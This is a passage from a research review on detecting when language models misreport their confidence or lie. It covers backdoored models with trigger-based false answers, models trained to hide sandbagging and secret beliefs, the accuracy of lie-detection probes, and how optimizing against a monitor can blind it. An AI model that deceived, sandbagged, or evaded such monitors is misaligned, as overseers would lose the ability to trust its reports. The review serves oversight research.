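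The best detector in this experiment is therefore the model's own rating of how much it believes its answer. This rating can catch a model that misleads the user but rates its answer candidly afterwards. It would miss a model that also inflated the rating, and an overseer worried about misreported uncertainty needs to catch inflated ratings.

### False answers that the model says it believes

Some models in the study rated their false answers highly. Asad and colleagues tested published models with backdoors, which are behaviours that training has tied to a trigger. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly unless the prompt contained a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp, in which case they tended to answer wrongly. Six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger worked reliably enough to analyse.

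Average belief in deceptive answers was 0.05 to 0.12 for models that were simply told to answer falsely, and 0.45 to 0.87 for backdoored models. The hardest case was a version of Qwen2.5-72B with the first-name trigger, which rated its false answers at 0.866 and its correct answers to prompts without the trigger at 0.889. In distinguishing these false answers from the correct ones, low belief had an AUROC of 0.53 and low token probability had an AUROC of 0.45, so neither was useful.

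In the other five combinations, belief ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and token probability from 0.70 to 0.98. This seems to favour the internal reading, but all the false answers came from prompts with the trigger and all the correct ones from prompts without it, so a score could do well by tracking the trigger rather than the falsehood.

The monitor flagged only 11% to 25% of the false answers as deceptive, because most of them showed no sign of trying to mislead. Training may have given the model a false belief, in which case the high rating is sincere and there is no misreport to find. Or it may have taught the model to reverse its answer whenever the trigger appears, without holding any opinion about the question. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

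### From prompted lies to trained ones

The same doubt affects lie detection generally. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. They reviewed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The trigger-based models that Asad's team used are among those that may have learned only a conditioned response.

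Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each has a hidden behaviour that it mentions in its reasoning but denies in its answers. One believes that the user is a woman. Asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form, but asked whether it knows the user's gender, it says it has no information. They removed training examples in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then tested some of the models on new kinds of question. The models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other, and those that secretly underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

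For comparison, the researchers also prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that they knew. They tested four detectors on both kinds of lie. Three of them use hidden states or token probabilities, as internal readings of confidence do:

- The Apollo probe reads the hidden states while the model writes its answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the hidden state at its yes or no.
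- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 questions that have nothing to do with the answer, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The remaining detector is another AI model that reads the reasoning and the answer. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. All figures are medians.

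| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All the detectors did better on prompted lies with more capable models. The three detectors in the table did much worse on trained lies. The model that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the lying model's belief.

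The two probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so they still ranked lies above honest answers most of the time. But their balanced accuracy was much closer to chance, especially for the Apollo probe. The researchers had set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary requests, which probably suited the trained models badly. They could have adjusted the threshold using labelled lies. An overseer without labels couldn't do this, so the AUROC overstates how useful the detector would be to her.

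To test whether training caused the decline, Cooney and colleagues gave untrained models the secret about the user's gender in a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these models, which suggests that training weakened it. The other two did badly even on the prompted version, so they seem not to work on this kind of lie at all.

Tests like these involve a circularity, because researchers can show that a model is lying only by showing that it believes something else, which already amounts to detecting the lie. They can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can detect, so the results will leave out any others. Measuring how often a gap between stated and internal confidence reveals a misreport would have the same problem.

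Even a detector's failure is hard to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to tell a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe for the true number, fitted only on conversations with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it was almost perfectly backwards. The probe may have learned the expected answer instead of the true number, because the two are always the same in conversations with allies. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true number was still readable, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. Fitting the second probe requires labelled examples of deception, however, and it may only have read a stored copy of the prompt, which stated the number outright.

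### Misstated confidence in a correct answer

All of these experiments concern false answers, but the physicist with the unassessed theorem worries that the answer may well be right while the 95% doesn't reflect how sure the model is. A direct test would prompt or train a model to overstate its confidence in answers that it otherwise gives honestly, and check whether the gap between its stated and internal confidence widens.

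The nearest case in *Confidently Deceptive* is the Persuasive prompt on ThoughtCrime, where the monitor flagged none of Qwen's answers under either that prompt or the Neutral one. The Persuasive prompt raised Qwen's commitment by about 10 points and its belief by about 5, while its average token probability rose by only 1.5. We would expect a difference in this direction if the prompt inflated stated confidence. The evidence is weak, though, because the prompt also asked for the answer that the model believes is factually correct, so Qwen may have chosen more carefully and had better grounds for confidence.

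Qwen also seems to have understated its belief in some answers. For answers that it gave under falsehood prompts and the monitor didn't flag, its average belief rating was 0.06 to 0.57, depending on the prompt and question set. When Qwen rated the same answers in a fresh conversation, the averages rose to 0.47 to 0.94. So asking a model to rate its answer again without the original instructions can show that those instructions shifted its rating, and this requires no answer key. However, Qwen refused to answer in some of these cases or presented its answer as incorrect, so a low rating may have been reasonable there.

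Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, did train models to misstate their confidence while still giving the right answers. Their models were classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories, and not language models. The worry is that a lender could turn unwanted applicants away by having its model report that it is too uncertain to decide. To produce this artificial doubt, the researchers trained the model, for the targeted group only, to give the correct category a probability of

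$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of categories and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The other categories share the rest equally. In the loan experiment there were two categories (the applicant will repay or won't) and $\varepsilon$ was 0.20, so the target was 60% for the correct one and 40% for the other. The targeted group was applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model was right about 94% of them both before and after this training, so a check on accuracy alone would have found nothing wrong.

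Measuring calibration on a reference set of cases with known outcomes reveals the false doubt. If a model is right 94% of the time about people for whom it reports 60% confidence, its expected calibration error rises. In the loan experiment, this error rose from 0.009 to 0.029. In an experiment on guessing ages from photographs, where the targeted group of white men made up 23% of the data, it rose from 0.067 to 0.173. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor confirm that the scores come from the model in use without seeing its parameters.

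A comparison of stated and internal confidence could easily miss this false doubt. The training lowered the model's output probabilities, so if a language model were altered in the same way and repeated those probabilities when asked, its stated confidence would match its token probabilities. The labels exposed the false doubt, but the method that uses them is unreliable if the reference set contains too few people from the targeted group. A high calibration error can also have innocent causes, so Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate further.

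### When deception is rare

The detection scores in *Confidently Deceptive* come from tests in which a large share of the answers were deceptive. The share is probably much lower in ordinary use, so a flagged answer would be less likely to be deceptive there than in the tests.

Suppose that a model gives 10,000 answers, 1% of which are deceptive, and that an overseer flags answers with low stated belief. Take an AUROC of 0.86, as for Qwen on MASK, and assume that the scores of deceptive and other answers follow two normal curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is then

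$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.86) \approx 1.53$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the overseer accepts false alarms on 15% of the non-deceptive answers, her threshold lies 1.04 standard deviations above their centre. The centre of the deceptive answers lies 0.49 above the threshold, so 69% of them exceed it. She catches 69 of the 100 deceptive answers and wrongly flags 15% of the other 9,900, which is 1,485. Only about 4% of her flags are right.

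A stricter threshold makes each flag more trustworthy but misses more of the deception:

| False alarms accepted | Deceptive answers caught (of 100) | Other answers flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 69 | 1,485 | 4% |
| 5% | 45 | 495 | 8% |
| 1% | 21 | 99 | 18% |

On MASK, where the monitor flagged 27% of Qwen's answers, about 63% of flags would be correct at the 15% setting. The two cases use the same detector and differ only in the share of deceptive answers.

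The overseer can set the threshold without an answer key. Because deception is rare in this example, flagging the 1,554 most suspicious answers gives a false alarm rate of about 15%. But she can't tell from the scores how many of those answers are deceptive. To estimate that, she would need to know how common deception is and whether the benchmark AUROC holds for her model and questions. The results on trained lies suggest that the AUROC may not hold.

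Flags like these are useful if someone can check the flagged answers. A reviewer who reads the 1,554 flagged answers would find 69 deceptive ones, compared with about 16 in the same number of answers chosen at random. If nobody can check an answer, as with the unassessed theorem, a flag only raises the probability that the answer is deceptive from 1% to about 4%.

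## What happens when models are trained to close the gap

Flagging an answer that nobody can check is of limited use, so developers might do better to change the model until its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. Several groups have tried this with prompts and further training. Most of their methods need an answer key, and closing the gap also changes what an overseer can learn from comparing the two kinds of confidence.

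### The case for faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose faithfulness as a goal because they think eliminating errors is too much to expect of a model. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% internal confidence in each of 100 answers. If it withholds them all, the user loses about 60 right answers. If it states them all flatly, it misleads the user about 40 times. If it hedges each one with a phrase such as "I think", the user can decide which ones are worth checking. Yona and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence, so the 40 or so hedged errors wouldn't count as hallucinations.

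They also argue that the goal is achievable, because a faithful model only has to detect its internal confidence, for example 0.6, and word its answer accordingly. Everything it needs for that is in its own weights. Eliminating errors would require the model's confidence to match the world, which nothing inside the model guarantees. As evidence that recognizing errors is harder, they cite an experiment in which developers trained models to confess. The models learned to report deliberate rule-breaking, but this didn't extend to factual errors.

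Under this proposal, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Yona and colleagues accept that a model will sometimes repeat a wrong answer every time, which they call an honest mistake that only more knowledge can fix. The physicist with the unassessed theorem wants to know whether the answer is right, so she would learn less from a faithful 95% than it seems.

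### Prompts that ask for self-awareness

The easiest method leaves the model's weights unchanged. *MetaFaith* had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write standing instructions for other models. The most successful kind described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedged language. *MetaFaith* also tested instructions with the hedges but no description of self-awareness, to find out which part mattered. The table gives cMFG, the faithfulness score described earlier, on questions about obscure facts, using the instructions that GPT-4o wrote.

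| Model | Simple request to express uncertainty | With sample hedges | With sample hedges and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The sample hedges alone produced between about half and five sixths of the improvement. This matters because a model that hedges every claim equally can score up to 0.75 on cMFG, and no score in the table is higher. The instructions may have taught the models to hedge in the right places or just to hedge more, and the main experiments' measures, cMFG and accuracy, can't distinguish the two. Human judges preferred the new answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time, but they could like a cautious tone without knowing whether it matched the model's confidence.

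The study also found that faithfulness and calibration are different targets. For most of the 16 models tested, cMFG was only weakly related to calibration error across question sets, and methods designed to improve calibration often lowered cMFG. One of them, a prompt that makes the model list facts and reflect on them, cut GPT-4o-mini's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.21 on the obscure facts. The scoring probably explains part of that drop. If a model's answers cover every level of internal confidence, even the worst possible wording scores about 0.25, so a score below that suggests that some levels had no answers and counted as 0.

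### Training on right answers

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that supervised methods base their confidence targets on whether the model's answers are correct. These methods therefore train calibration, even when their developers describe the target as the model's internal state.

CogAlign is a clear example. Its developers, Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, sample ten answers to each question and sort them into right answers, refusals, and wrong answers grouped by meaning. They then compute a target for the stated confidence:

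$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} 0.25\,(1-u)\left(1-\dfrac{H}{\ln 10}\right) & \text{if } A = 0 \\[2ex] A + 0.25\,(1-A)\,\dfrac{H}{\ln 10} & \text{if } A > 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the share of right answers, $u$ is the share of refusals, and $H$ is the entropy of the wrong groups. When $A > 0$, refusals count as one more group in $H$. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for stating a confidence close to the target and gives a bonus for a right answer.

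In the running example, seven of the ten samples are Mercury and three are Venus. The share of right answers is 0.3 and there is only one group of wrong answers, so the target is 0.30, while the sampling consistency of "Mercury" is 0.70. If all ten samples were Mercury, the sampling consistency would be 1.00 and the target 0.25. Li and colleagues call their target the model's internal confidence, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer can't get a target above 0.25. Computing the target also requires knowing that the answer is Venus.

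CogAlign works fairly well as a calibration method. It cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from 0.254 to 0.064 and raised AUROC from 0.565 to 0.673, without lowering accuracy much. But the models remained overconfident on questions they couldn't answer. When all ten samples were wrong and mostly different from one another, average stated confidence fell from 9.3 to 5.4 out of 10, still far above the formula's target of below 0.5.

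In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tried a simpler target and set the procedure and stopping rule in advance. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of right answers to each question into a confidence level, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer with that confidence. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the originals fixed. Cacioli planned to train only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model falsehoods.

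After training, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy on held-out questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Nearly all the remaining training questions had a target confidence of 95%, so the model could fit them by outputting 95% every time.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which wasn't in the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, better than the entropy of the model's first answer token (0.701) and close to a probe on its last layer (0.805). When Cacioli shuffled the targets between questions, AUROC stayed at chance, so the model had learned something from the targets themselves. But it almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Answers it rated 5% were right 22% of the time, and those it rated 95% were right 77% of the time, so both numbers were about 18 points too extreme. Accuracy again dropped by 7.5 points. The result comes from one training run on one small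 model and needs replication, but it is good evidence that training can bring information about correctness into the stated number, which supports the readout-failure explanation for this model.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a larger gain in calibration. Training cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the average excess of stated confidence over accuracy from 52 points to about 5, while accuracy stayed near 35%. A model could achieve much of this improvement by always stating about 36%, but its Brier score would then be 0.230. The trained model scored 0.166, so its stated confidence must also have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

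### Training with hidden states

A probe's output could serve as the target instead. Sahil Kale does part of this in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*. Kale trained a probe to predict correctness from the model's hidden states after it had answered, then trained a second small predictor to reproduce the probe's output from the hidden state before the answer. The second predictor recovered much of the advantage of waiting for the answer. Neither step changed the language model, so its stated confidence stayed the same.

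Developers could fine-tune the model to state the probe's confidence estimate. The steering correction in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* adjusts stated confidence separately for each answer, whereas fine-tuning would build the adjustment into the weights. The model would learn the probe's mistakes, and fitting the probe would still require an answer key.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, drop the stated number altogether. The language model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a separate estimator scores the answer. The estimator is a full copy of a language model with one extra layer that turns its last hidden state into a confidence. Training alternates between the two:

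1. With the estimator fixed, reinforcement learning rewards the language model for right answers and for reasoning that makes the estimator's score accurate.
2. With the language model fixed, the researchers collect new answers, mark them right or wrong, and refit the estimator.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE |
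|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training only for right answers | 0.523 | 0.376 |
| Stated, after training for calibration too | 0.596 | 0.100 |
| Estimator, scoring the answers of the calibration-trained model | 0.753 | 0.081 |
| Alternating training | 0.800 | 0.107 |

Training that rewarded the model for stating its confidence accurately removed most of the calibration error but only slightly improved how well the stated number ranked answers. The estimator ranked the same model's answers far better, so the stated number still left out much of the information about correctness.

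### Training without an answer key

These training methods all require questions whose answers can be checked. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested one that doesn't in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* Before fine-tuning, they recorded the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer to each training question. They then fine-tuned the model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer on the rest.

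Before label-free training, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 44.5% of the test questions. Afterwards, it was wrong on 16.4% of those it chose to answer. A version that learned from an answer key when to abstain was wrong on 14.9%. Asaria and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two methods in any of six models, though they point out that this doesn't prove the methods are equal. They trained each model only once. After the label-free training, the Llama model answered only 38% of the questions, and Qwen3-1.7B answered 8%.

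The method's main weakness was wrong answers with high token probability. The training target was the model's own answer, so the method taught the model to repeat these errors. Asaria and colleagues put them at 36% of all questions, which must refer to a more permissive threshold than the one in the comparison above, where no model answered more than about 7% of the questions wrongly. Token probabilities give no warning of these errors, so training a model to follow its token probabilities can't remove them.

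### Faithful and still overconfident

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000 answers and states 95% confidence in each. Developers then train it until its stated confidence exactly equals its sampling consistency.

| Answers | Sampling consistency | Share that are right | Stated before training | Stated after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| 300 | 70% | 50% | 95% | 70% |
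| 200 | 55% | 40% | 95% | 55% |

Training here lowers ECE from 0.37 to 0.215. It also raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.64, because the model now gives lower confidence to answers that are more often wrong. The average gap falls from 15.5 points to 0. But the model is still overconfident by 21.5 points on average, and an overseer who sees only the gap can't detect this. The 500 answers at 95% confidence are still right 70% of the time.

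If the developers had used an answer key instead, the model would state 70%, 50% and 40%. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would be 15 to 25 points below its sampling consistency on every answer. An overseer who treated gaps as misreports would clear the overconfident model and suspect the calibrated one of understating its confidence.

### What a remaining gap means

Training a model to be faithful could still make the gap more useful for finding misreports. The earlier example assumed that 20% of statements are misreports, that half of the misreports produce a gap, and that 20% of honest statements do too. A gap becomes strong evidence if training removes nine tenths of the accidental gaps and leaves the misreports alone, but not if it removes nine tenths of both. The table shows each case for 1,000 statements.

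| | Honest statements with a gap (of 800) | Misreports with a gap (of 200) | Chance of a misreport if there is a gap | Chance if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 160 | 100 | 38% | 14% |
| Training removes only accidental gaps | 16 | 100 | 86% | 11% |
| Training removes gaps of both kinds | 16 | 10 | 38% | 20% |

In the last row, a gap is as strong a sign of misreporting as before, because the ratio of the two rates hasn't changed. But the overseer now catches 10 misreports instead of 100, and finding no gap barely lowers the probability of a misreport below the 20% base rate.

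Which row applies depends partly on how the model closes the gap. Suppose the training penalizes the difference between a stated confidence of 95% and a sampling consistency of 60%. The model can avoid the penalty by stating 60%, or by giving the same answer in 95% of samples, which raises the measured consistency to match the stated confidence. In general, optimizing a model against a monitor can make the monitor uninformative.

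Two of the methods above limit this risk. Asaria and colleagues computed their reading once, from the model before training, so training couldn't change it. Xu and colleagues rewarded the language model when the estimator's score matched the correct answer, so misleading the estimator wouldn't have increased the reward. In the first round, with the estimator fixed, its ECE on the training domain fell from 0.087 to 0.055. A reward for agreement between the statement and the reading isn't tied to the correct answer, and an overseer without an answer key can't add that check.

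### Keeping one reading out of training

A developer could train a model's stated confidence to match one measure of its internal confidence and reserve another for checking. This helps more when the two measures are more independent. Token probability and sampling consistency tend to rise together, so training on one and reserving the other would provide little protection.

A probe on hidden states is a better candidate. In the Qwen3-8B results, the estimator still ranked answers much better than the stated number did after training on that number, so a reserved reading can contain information the statement lacks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* already uses a probe in roughly this way. The probe can be read at any point in the forecasting model's reasoning, and it stayed better calibrated than the stated probabilities on questions from two sources outside its training data.

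Both of these readings were trained on correct answers, however, so like any correctness probe they would also flag honest errors. Xu and colleagues' estimator is also a separate model, so its score may be closer to a second opinion than to a measure of the first model's internal confidence.

Fine-tuning can also make a probe out of date, because it changes the hidden states that the probe reads. Xu and colleagues refitted their estimator after each round for a similar reason, which required new labels. A frozen copy of the model from before training avoids this problem, but it lacks anything the model learns during training. If the training also teaches the model that Venus is the hottest planet, the new model may honestly state 95% confidence in Venus while the old copy answers Venus in only three samples out of ten. The 65-point gap would then reflect learning rather than misreporting.

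Developers can also spoil a reserved reading without training on it. If they train ten versions of a model and release the one whose stated confidence agrees best with the probe, they have selected for that agreement, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers should therefore not use the reserved reading to choose between versions.

The model's decisions might be a better check to keep out of training than another measure of its confidence in the same answer. The betting questions that Smolin and Wilder used would test whether a model that states 95% confidence also accepts bets that are only worth taking above 90%. This test doesn't use sampling or probes, so training stated confidence to match them wouldn't automatically change which bets the model accepts, though it could do so indirectly. A model trained on many such bets would learn to pass the test.

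After training, a developer needs to test whichever check they reserved on known misreports. One way is to prompt or fine-tune a copy of the trained model to overstate its confidence on questions with known answers, then measure how often the check detects the overstatement. If it rarely does, a gap of 0 on the unassessed theorem is no reason to trust the 95%.
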